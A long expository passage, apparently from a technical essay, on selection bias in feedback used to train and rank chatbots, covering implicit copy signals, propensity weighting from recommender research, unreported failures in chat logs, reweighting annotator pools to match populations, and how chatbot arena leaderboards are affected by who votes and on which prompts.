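Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies an answer if and only if the user likes it and is inclined to act. The log doesn't directly show either condition. An uncopied answer may be one the user disliked, whether or not they were inclined to act, or one they liked but felt no need to copy. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked will therefore undervalue good conversation, which people rarely copy.

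ImplicitRM uses a language model to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small neural networks read that list. One estimates q, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user acts. For an uncopied answer, the current estimates imply these probabilities:

- liked, but the user is passive: q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)
- disliked, and the user is active: (1 − q)t / (1 − qt)
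- disliked, and the user is passive: (1 − q)(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

The denominator is the probability of no copy. Training then adjusts the first network as if copied answers were certainly liked and uncopied answers were liked with the first of these probabilities. It adjusts the second network in the same way, using the probability that the user was active. The new estimates give new group probabilities, and the steps repeat.

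Suppose users like 80% of a certain kind of answer, copy a quarter of the ones they like, and copy none of the others. They then copy 20% of all the answers. They like three-quarters of the remaining 80%, because 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.75. Adding the copied answers to the liked but uncopied ones gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, which is the correct share.

The paper's unbiasedness theorem generalises this sum. If the group probabilities are correct, the training loss equals, on average, the loss a developer would minimise if they knew every user's opinion. But the developer must already know q and t to calculate these probabilities correctly.

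### One copy rate, many explanations

A 20% copy rate fits many combinations of liking and acting. These two produce exactly the same log:

| Per 1,000 answers | 80% liked, 25% acting | 40% liked, 50% acting |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 200 | 200 |
| Liked, user passive | 600 | 200 |
| Disliked, user active | 50 | 300 |
| Disliked, user passive | 150 | 300 |

The alternating estimation cannot distinguish between the two pairs of rates. Starting from the first pair, the formulas assign 75% of uncopied answers to the liked group, and the next estimate of liking is again 80%. Starting from the second pair, they assign 25%, and the estimate stays at 40%. If both estimates start at 50%, repeating the calculation brings both to about 45%, the square root of 0.2.

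The two networks also have the same design and read the same input. Swapping q with t leaves the training procedure unchanged, so the copy data can't determine which network has learned to predict liking and which has learned to predict acting.

Reading the text helps only if the developer assumes something about how liking an answer, or acting on it, varies with the text. Wang and colleagues observe that users copy satisfying answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from open-ended conversation. If the copy rates were 20% for factual answers and 2% for conversation, users might dislike the conversation or just have no use for a copy of it. If copying depended only on the prompt and on whether users liked the answer, copy rates would correctly rank answers to the same prompt. But users may copy a block of code more readily than an explanation they liked equally well, even when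 both answer the same request.

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) defines success as recovering each result's relevance up to a common scaling factor, and shows that even this can be impossible with large real datasets.

ImplicitRM's derivation also assumes that liking and acting are independent given the text. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) calls the equivalent assumption about recommendations "rarely true (or at least cannot be examined)". The assumption can fail when people send the same prompt for different reasons. Someone writing a report, for example, may be both easier to please and more likely to copy the response.

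The estimate of liking can still be right despite this dependence, if t is the acting rate among users who like the answer. The copy rate always equals that rate multiplied by the share of users who like the answer. The estimate goes wrong if a developer takes t from a survey of all users. Suppose 40% of users like an answer and half of them act, but only 30% of all users act. Dividing the 20% copy rate by 30% gives 67% liking instead of 40%.

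### What the simulated copies test

To test the method, Wang and colleagues simulated copies on three public datasets of scored answers. They used helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and harmfulness ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median into liked and disliked answers.

In the simulation, users always act on answers they like and act half the time on answers they dislike. This violates the independence assumption but doesn't affect the data, because users never copy answers they dislike. The researchers then removed copies at random to control what share of liked answers still had a copy.

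Every liked answer therefore has the same chance of being copied. The simulation leaves out the problem ImplicitRM was designed to solve, which is that satisfied users are more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others.

The comparison covered 15 other methods. The simplest treats uncopied answers as disliked. Several others come from research on learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and typically assume that every unlabelled example is equally likely to be positive. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain.

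| Dataset | Uncopied treated as disliked | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although another method had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's when users copied a tenth of the answers they liked, and 0.10 higher when they copied nine-tenths.

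Some of that lead may have little to do with learning who copies. Suppose users copy a quarter of the answers they like. A model that treats uncopied answers as disliked learns to score a plainly good answer at 0.25. Two interchangeable networks whose outputs multiply to give the copy rate would each score it at 0.5 if they split the rate evenly. That is closer to the correct score of 1, even though neither network has learned why people copy.

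When Wang and colleagues froze the acting network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that acting rates differ between answers. But in this simulation all liked answers have the same acting rate, so R² may have fallen only because the frozen network had the wrong average rate.

They also used the reward models to train two small language models and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the results on three safety tests. ImplicitRM did best on every test. On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful prompts, one of the models gave safe responses 88% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 77% for the simplest method and 84% for the best rival.

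These safety gains depend on simulated users copying only the less harmful answers, which they do because the labels are ratings of harm. A real user who asks for malware is more likely to copy working malware than a refusal. Training on real copies could therefore make a model less safe, even with a perfect correction for selection. The paper lists a milder form of this measurement error, accidental clicks, among its limitations.

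### Songs that listeners did not choose

Researchers working on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, used the same model earlier. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user saw an item multiplied by the probability that it was relevant. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023) calculates the probability that a user saw an item without clicking on it, with the same formula that ImplicitRM uses for its second group. These researchers also have a few datasets with ratings of items that users did not choose.

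The best-known example comes from Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected the data in August and September 2006 and described them in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first presented in 2007). Each participant heard about ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000 and rated them from one to five stars. The main analysis used 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs on their own initiative.

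The random songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the songs people had chosen to rate. About 1,700 ratings were for songs the same person had also rated in normal use, and the two ratings usually agreed, so measurement error explains little of the difference. Most of the difference comes from which songs people heard and which of those they rated.

About 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

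The random ratings also showed that the usual test of a recommender, predicting held-out self-selected ratings, can pick a model that does worse on the full catalogue. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) compared five models trained on self-selected ratings. The two that allowed a listener's opinion of a song to affect whether the listener rated it predicted the random ratings best, but a model that ignored selection predicted the held-out self-selected ratings better than they did.

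Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used a small part of the random ratings to estimate propensities:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The self-selected data give every term on the right side of the formula except P(r stars), the share of all songs that listeners would give r stars, which can be estimated from a random sample. In the original thumbs example, 1.6% of conversations have a rating, half of those ratings are positive, and an audit sample would show that 80% of all conversations are satisfactory. The formula then gives a response rate of 0.5 × 1.6% / 0.8, or 1%, for satisfied users and 0.5 × 1.6% / 0.2, or 4%, for dissatisfied ones.

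Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random song ratings for this purpose and tested on the rest. Inverse propensity weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

They also built a dataset in which 290 online workers browsed a simulated shop for a coat. Each worker rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Here the researchers estimated propensities from characteristics of the shoppers and the coats, without any random ratings. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in many ways, but one would expect a smaller gain when opinion affects who rates and the propensity model cannot account for it.

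Chat logs seldom contain anything comparable. A radio service can play any song to any listener and ask for a rating, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person's request, and a stranger may not know whether it helped. The closest equivalent would be to pick conversations at random and ask the users whether they liked the answer. If 40% said yes, a 20% copy rate would mean satisfied users copied half the time. But many users would ignore the question. The Yahoo study had this weakness too, because its listeners had volunteered, even though its songs were chosen at random.

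Changing the interface at random is easier but reveals less. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains how search engines can swap two results and compare clicks. The results are as relevant as before, so any change in clicks comes from their position. A chatbot developer could likewise make the copy button smaller for a random half of users. If copying fell from 20% to 10%, the acting rate must have halved, but the developer couldn't tell whether it fell from 50% to 25% or from 25% to 12.5%.

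Without such randomisation, even search engines can correct for only some kinds of click behaviour. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) proves that the standard corrections can be unbiased only if the probability of a click rises linearly with relevance. If users copied excellent answers readily but adequate ones almost never, a correction of this type would be biased.

### When a few ratings carry most of the weight

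Schnabel and colleagues also tested the weights on simulated film ratings, in which users mostly rated films they liked. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.10 stars and another 0.03. When averaged over only the observed ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.01 and 0.17, so the worse predictions looked better. Inverse propensity weighting with the correct propensities recovered both true errors.

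Correct weights can still give a very noisy estimate. Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 factual conversations, where 10% of users leave a rating, and 5,000 personal ones, where 0.1% do. The 500 factual ratings each get a weight of 10, and the five personal ratings each get a weight of 1,000. Half of the estimate then depends on five people, and if one of them had given the opposite rating, the estimate would move by ten percentage points.

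A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. Another is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of conversations, which keeps the estimated share of satisfied users between 0 and 100%. Schnabel and colleagues call this self-normalising and note that it often reduces noise but adds a small bias.

| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Bias | Typical random error | Total error (root mean square) |
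|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 70% | 0 points | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 77% | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 86% | 16.4 points | 2.4 points | 16.5 points |

The moderate cap gives a slightly better estimate than no cap, as Schnabel and colleagues predicted in saying that overestimating small propensities can help. The strict cap gives a stable but badly wrong answer, because it nearly removes the personal conversations. Choosing a good cap requires some idea of how different those conversations are, and we have only five ratings to judge by.

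Doubly robust estimators use a second model to reduce the reliance on weights. The model predicts satisfaction m(X) for every conversation from its recorded characteristics X, and the weighted ratings then correct the predictions:

q̂ = (1/N) × Σ [m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π̂(X)]

As before, R is 1 if the user rated and π̂ is the estimated propensity. On average, the corrections are zero if the predictions are right, even with wrong propensities, and they cancel any error in the predictions if the propensities are right. Good predictions also make the estimate less noisy, because the large weights then multiply small differences.

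Double robustness protects against a poorly fitted model, but nonignorable selection can bias both models at once. In the original thumbs example, a model trained on the ratings predicts 50% satisfaction for every conversation, and the propensity model gives every conversation the same 1.6% chance of being rated. The corrections average zero, so the estimate stays at 50%, although the true share is 80%.

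The method also needs real negative ratings. Wang and colleagues applied a doubly robust estimator to their simulated copies, treating uncopied answers as disliked. On HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, this gave a lower R² than no correction.

Recommender researchers have developed more stable propensity-based methods, and *StableDR* (2022) tested one on the Yahoo and Coat data because both include ratings of randomly chosen items. But propensities are still hard to find. Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) point out in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* that a true propensity requires data on what users would have chosen with full information, which nobody has. They instead use a formula based on an item's popularity, tuned to recommend a wider range of items without losing much accuracy. This may suit a shop, but the formula doesn't estimate who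 would have responded.

### What users write back

Unlike copies, replies contain direct evidence of dissatisfaction, because users often correct a chatbot or ask again. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* labelled every user message after the first in a small set of conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models.

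| User message | WildChat messages with feedback | LMSYS messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 | 43 of 74 |
| Third | 24 of 30 | 26 of 32 |
| Fourth | 26 of 29 | 13 of 17 |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 | 24 of 25 |

Positive feedback was rare. The table is a poor guide to typical conversations, because selection affects both columns. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them, and every WildChat conversation in the sample had at least two user messages. Most WildChat users write only one, so the table omits people who gave up after a bad first answer.

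Using a model to find feedback adds measurement error. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but they cannot detect a complaint that the user never wrote.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained older models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B's score rose from 6.1 to 6.9 on a test of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a test of longer, more detailed requests. Training instead on new answers to randomly chosen prompts raised the second score to 28.7. One explanation they offer is that a model learns from complaints to guess at unstated wishes, which makes it worse at following instructions that are already clear.

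A developer who combines complaints with copies still can't determine the satisfaction rate because, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down, there are two observed rates and three unknowns.

### Failures that nobody mentions

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that users didn't point out. They had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures, whether or not the user had mentioned them. It found a failure in 63% of the conversations.

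| Sign of the failure in the conversation | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |

The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. In another, the chatbot pursues a plausible goal that is not the user's, and neither of them mentions it. In a third, the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. These users might well give a thumbs-up.

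If the labels are right, users gave an overt sign of trouble in about 21% of failed conversations, counting the mixed cases. This estimates the response propensity of users whom the chatbot failed, which ordinary feedback logs cannot provide. But 63% of the conversations have only one user message, so those users sent no later message that could have contained a complaint. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that are invisible drops to 50%.

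The labels are also uncertain, because satisfied users leave abruptly too and nobody asked these users what they thought. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there was a failure and how visible it was in 94% of conversations, but both worked from the same short list of signals that models had extracted earlier. When they read the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. Even when the two models agree, both can be wrong about what a user wanted.

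Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models to see whether the problem persists. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the invisibility is a result of the study's design, because no user saw the new answers or could object to them.

How often users complain also seems to depend on the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it is broken. In creative writing, the chatbot was especially likely to miss the user's goal without either side mentioning it. A developer who ranked problems by the number of complaints would tend to fix coding failures first, even if the chatbot failed writers just as often.

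## Annotator pools reweighted to match a population

Users decide whether to leave feedback, but a developer who pays annotators can choose whom to recruit and can ask them about their age, education or politics. If older people make up a smaller share of the pool than of the population in a census, the developer can give the older annotators more weight. This is post-stratification again, with groups of people in place of topics. It works only if the annotators from each group judge answers as the rest of that group would.

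### Copying the labels of scarce annotators

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted survey weights to training data. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It gives everyone in group s the same weight:

w = P_s / S_s

P_s is the group's share of the population, and S_s is its share of the pool. PAIR then multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and copies each label until it appears that many times.

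Suppose the population is half type A, who rarely find tweets offensive, and half type B, who often do. A tweet has six labels from A and three from B. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each B label once, and the tweet ends up with six labels from each type.

Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real tweets with simulated annotators. For each tweet, they started with the share of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive, then lowered that share by 5 to 30 percentage points for type A annotators and raised it by the same amount for type B. At 20 points, a tweet that half the population finds offensive offends 30% of A and 70% of B. In a pool of six A and three B annotators, 43% would call the tweet offensive on average, and copying restores the 50%.

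They then trained a small language model on each of four sets of labels: those from a balanced pool, those from two pools with too few type B annotators, and those from one of these two pools after PAIR. For offensive language, the model trained on PAIR's labels predicted the share of people who would object about as well as the model trained on the balanced pool. The other two models' errors grew as the difference between the annotator types increased. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly differed among the four models, because shifting the predicted share by a few points changes the verdict only for tweets near the cutoff.

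PAIR did not clearly improve results for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of hate speech in the data, but the scoring may have contributed. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech, a 20-point difference puts type A at zero, type B at 20% and the simulated population at 10%. The scoring still compares predictions with the original zero, which penalises a model for learning from a balanced pool. This problem disappears on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had flagged, and there PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

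The simulation shows that reweighting works when selection is ignorable. Selection was ignorable here because the simulation drew the pool's B annotators at random from all B people.

### The cost of uneven weights

Copying three labels does not add three opinions. If annotators' judgements are independent and equally variable, the variance of a weighted average is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². Setting that equal to σ²/n, the variance for n equally weighted people, gives Kish's effective sample size:

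n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the PAIR example, six weights of 1 and three of 2 give an effective sample size of 12² / 18 = 8. The 12 labels are as precise as eight from a balanced pool, and slightly less precise than the original nine would be with equal weights. An analyst who treated them as 12 separate opinions would report a margin of error about 18% too narrow. Unlike the figures for the vaccine surveys, this effective sample size does not account for selection bias.

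Reweighting makes estimates much less precise when a small group of annotators has to represent a large share of the population. The size of that share depends on which population the developer has in mind.

### Users, citizens and people affected

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators are under 45. The younger annotators judge 30% of a chatbot's answers unsafe and the older annotators 50%, so the unweighted average is 36%.

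| Target population | Share under 45 | Weight if under 45 | Weight if 45 or over | Answers judged unsafe | Kish's effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's users | 75% | 1.07 | 0.83 | 35% | 99 |
| All adults in the country | 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 40% | 84 |
| Patients of a clinic that uses the chatbot | 10% | 0.14 | 3.00 | 48% | 37 |

All three estimates can be correct, because they estimate different quantities. Users are the natural target population for a measure of satisfaction. For rules about how a chatbot should discuss elections or abortion, a developer may want the target to be all citizens. For a measure of harm, the relevant people may never have used the product. Of these three groups, a census covers only the citizens. Developers often don't know their users' education or ethnicity, and a survey to find out would have its own nonresponse.

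Weights also cannot represent a group with no members in the pool. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Many participants discussed the Israel–Palestine conflict. The sample included 47 people from Israel but very few from other Middle Eastern or Muslim countries, so no weighting could make it represent the people most affected.

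PRISM also includes samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues drew random juries from the American sample, let each jury pick the model it rated highest, and checked how other groups had rated that model. Compared with representative juries of 100, all-male juries tended to pick models that suited both the other participants and the sample as a whole less well. All-white juries did slightly better than representative ones for the sample as a whole but worse for non-white participants. A census-weighted average can also serve a minority poorly, because a group that makes up 5% of the population gets 5% of the weight, however much an answer harms it.

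### Weighting on several characteristics

Post-stratifying on age, education, ethnicity and region together requires the population share of every combination, and many combinations will have few annotators or none. Raking needs only the population shares for each characteristic separately. It adjusts the weights to match the shares for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until they match all four.

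Take all adults as the target, with 50% under 45 and 35% holding a degree:

| Group | Annotators | After matching age | After matching education | After repeating | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 40 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 0.38 |
| Under 45, no degree | 30 | 21.4 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 1.16 |
| 45 or over, degree | 20 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 0.99 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 10 | 16.7 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 3.02 |

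Matching education raises the under-45 share to 52.7%, so the procedure adjusts the age weights again, and after a few rounds both age and education match the population. Kish's effective sample size is now 64, down from 84 when weighting on age alone, and ten people have 30% of the total weight.

Raking keeps the pool's own association between age and education. For example, young graduates could make up 20% of adults but only 15% of the raked sample, even though the sample's totals for age and for education are both correct. Analysts who know the population shares for pairs of characteristics can rake on those pairs as well.

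Multilevel regression with post-stratification starts with a regression that predicts opinion from the characteristics and pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, with small groups pulled the most. Suppose 40% of all annotators call an answer unsafe, groups typically differ from that by about 10 points, and 70% of a certain group call it unsafe. The model's estimate for that group is about 49% if it has 10 people and 64% if it has 100. The analyst then predicts the opinion of every combination of characteristics, including those with no annotators, and averages the predictions by population share. This reduces noise, but predictions for groups with few or no annotators depend heavily on the model. Each question also needs its own regression, whereas a single set of raking weights can be used for a whole survey.

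Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a method of this kind to rank 28 chatbots. All three work at Prolific, the company that recruited the 23,404 British and American participants. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and chose a winner. The statistical model gives each chatbot an overall skill and adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, then computes

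population skill = overall skill + (1/√3) × Σ (group's population share × group's adjustment)

The sum covers the groups on all three characteristics. Because the method adds a separate adjustment for each group, it needs only the totals for each characteristic, as raking does. For the same reason, it would miss a preference found only among young conservatives. Neither country's census has a question about party, so the political shares must come from another source.

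Chatbot rankings varied most by age. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Chance alone would change the order of closely matched chatbots, but the groups were of similar size, so chance probably does not explain the larger differences by age. One of Mistral's models ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.

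Reweighting may barely change the overall result even when groups disagree strongly. Suppose a chatbot's adjustments are +0.3 for the youngest of three age groups, 0 for the middle one and −0.3 for the oldest. Ignoring ties, it beats an otherwise equal rival 59% of the time among the young and 41% among the old. If the population is 25% young and 40% old instead of evenly split, the chatbot's overall win rate falls only from 50% to 49%. A developer would learn more from separate rankings for each age group than from the reweighted one.

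### Whether people who join resemble those who don't

All these methods assume that selection into the pool is ignorable once the recorded characteristics are known. The assumption would fail if, for example, heavy computer users were more likely to join and more lenient than other people of the same age and education.

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested the assumption for the Pew Research Center. In the summer of 2016, three companies interviewed more than 30,000 people who had volunteered for online surveys. The questionnaire included 24 questions for which government and other high-quality surveys provided reliable benchmarks, on subjects such as voting, volunteering and household size. The researchers weighted the answers first on age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region, then with party, ideology, voter registration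 and evangelical identity added.

| Weighting | Average error across 24 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 points |
| Most accurate method tested | 6.0 points |

Demographic weighting removed less than a tenth of the error. It might remove more in a badly unbalanced pool, since these companies had already recruited to demographic quotas. But the remaining error shows that the volunteers differed from other people of the same age, sex, race, education and region. More elaborate statistical methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points.

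Larger samples did not reduce the error either. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the error after raking on all the variables stayed at 6.3 points. With an error that large on a yes-or-no question, the survey is no more accurate than a random sample of 63 people.

The political variables helped most with questions closely related to them. For questions about voting and other political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights, about 19 with demographic weights, and 10.6 with both demographic and political variables. The political variables made little difference to estimates of household composition and made those of personal finances slightly worse.

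For judgements of AI answers, the equivalent variables might be how often people use chatbots and how much they trust them. PRISM recorded how often its participants used them, and 10% were not familiar with language models. A developer could weight on either variable if a good national survey had asked the same question about it. The developer could also test the weights directly by asking a random sample of the population, recruited by post, to judge the same AI answers as the pool. Pew's data give good reason to expect some error to remain after weighting, but they cannot predict its size because they are ten years old and concern people's lives rather than their opinions of chatbots.

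### How much demographics explain

Demographic weights can change an estimate only if demographic groups rate differently. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight safety datasets with models that separate how harshly each annotator rates from how bad each item is. Accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity reduced the variance between annotators by 5.25% on average. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries by shared values, reduced it by 5.08%, and in six datasets it improved predictions even when the model already included demographics.

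About 95% of the variance between annotators therefore lies within demographic groups. If annotators' severity has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, demographic groups typically differ from the overall average by only about two points, so reweighting them can seldom change the overall result much. Individuals typically differ from their group's average by nearly 10 points. If the people who join a pool are more lenient than their group by half that amount, the estimate is off by about five points, and reweighting doesn't correct the error. The large variation within groups makes such a difference possible, but it isn't evidence that joiners differ from their group.

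Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar result for two datasets of hateful and offensive language. Once their model accounted for each annotator's individual rating tendency, no demographic trait or attitude kept a clear overall effect on ratings. The method pushes small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have missed weak ones. Some traits still affected ratings of certain texts. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

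Such differences can average out across a dataset and still change the labels of individual items. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five raters judging AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 biased image-and-prompt pairs that panels of other raters passed as safe. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation without regard to culture would pass roughly 10% of items that people from some cultural background consider unsafe. Weights help here only if they apply to each item's labels and each item has labels from the group in question.

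Knowing who is rating seems to add less for ordinary preferences between chatbot answers. In PRISM, model rankings changed with the region sampled, and one model gained seven places when only participants born in Africa were counted. But random samples of 100 people also reordered the middle of the ranking considerably, so some of the regional differences are probably noise.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to compare models blind. The participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to the original model, but adapting it to each person's past ratings brought only a marginal further gain. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that personal information improved predictions of PRISM participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's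 pooled choices improved them by 1.11 points.

Neither result means that people want the same thing. Chen and colleagues found stable differences, especially in how much people reward length, but six conversations per person were too few to measure them well. Every participant in both studies came from a paid online panel, so the results cannot show how the preferences of people outside such panels differ.

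Weighting also does not correct measurement error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If an underrepresented group includes several such annotators, weighting it up gives their answers more influence.

### What preference datasets leave out

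Most public datasets do not record enough about their annotators to calculate weights. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about annotators, and found eight. None had an annotator pool balanced on both. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the idea of randomly selected citizen panels to training data. It relies on PRISM and notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographics as detailed as PRISM's.

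Annotators may also misreport their age or nationality, which gives them the wrong weight. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth to nationality, partly because people with two passports may declare whichever nationality earns them more on a crowdwork platform.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) list further omissions. Datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often a time stamp, but they do not reliably identify the annotator. Without identifiers, nobody can tell how many people produced the labels. If 50 annotators supply 200 labels each, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 labels are about as informative as 913 labels from different people (10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.05)).

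Records of workload, breaks and what annotators read beforehand are usually missing too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful conditions, such as hours of labelling violent material, change what annotators reward. They have a plan for testing this but no results yet. If they are right, a pool that matches the census on every recorded variable could still give biased labels, because the whole pool would be working under conditions that the population does not share.

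## Public chatbot arenas: who votes and on which prompts

Visitors to public comparison sites bring their own prompts and decide whether to vote, whereas paid annotators judge prompts that a developer gives them. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Visitors see the models' names only after voting.

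*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate. The site opened in October 2024 and requires no account. Users can vote on a whole conversation or react to single messages. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts, mostly in French, and 250,000 votes and reactions.

Both sites turn their votes into leaderboards. Four kinds of selection affect the rankings: which people visit, what they ask, which comparisons they vote on, and which models the site enters and how often it shows them.

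### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and also used for sports, gives every chatbot i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes one model's score and measures the others against it. On the published scale, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the stronger model, and a 100-point gap means it wins 64% of the time.

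The model adjusts scores for the strength of opponents. A chatbot that wins 60% of its votes against opponents rated 1,000 gets a score of about 1,070, while one that wins half against opponents rated 1,200 gets 1,200. Showing some chatbots more often, or against stronger opponents, therefore doesn't by itself bias the scores, as long as each chatbot has a single score that applies to every prompt and every voter.

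### What random, blind pairing protects

Voters can't easily favour a brand because the site hides the models' names, and they can't save their hardest questions for a model they dislike because the site draws the pair of models. Both models answer the same prompt for the same person, so a harsh voter or an impossible question affects both.

Compar:IA departs from this design in part by letting users choose which models to compare. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French votes for one answer over the other. They found that 72% came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users had chosen. Users who choose the two models may have a particular question in mind. Position made no difference, as the model labelled A won 49.9% of the time.

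Random pairing makes the comparison fair among the people who vote, on the prompts they bring, but it gives no reason to think that other people would vote the same way. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA's users lean toward people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that schools and universities use the site widely. A national digital-skills platform has since added the site to its AI curriculum and expects to bring more than 1.5 million students in 2026, five times the number of visitors the site had recorded by February. If many of them vote, the ranking could change even if the models stay the same. Compar:IA collects no demographic information, so nobody can apply the demographic weights that work for annotator pools.

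### Weighting a leaderboard by prompt type

Suppose a chatbot beats a rival 60% of the time on coding prompts and 45% of the time on all other prompts. Its overall win rate depends on what share of the voters' prompts are about coding.

| Source of prompts | Share that is coding | Chatbot's win rate | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 60% | 54% | +28 points |
| Real use | 20% | 48% | −14 points |

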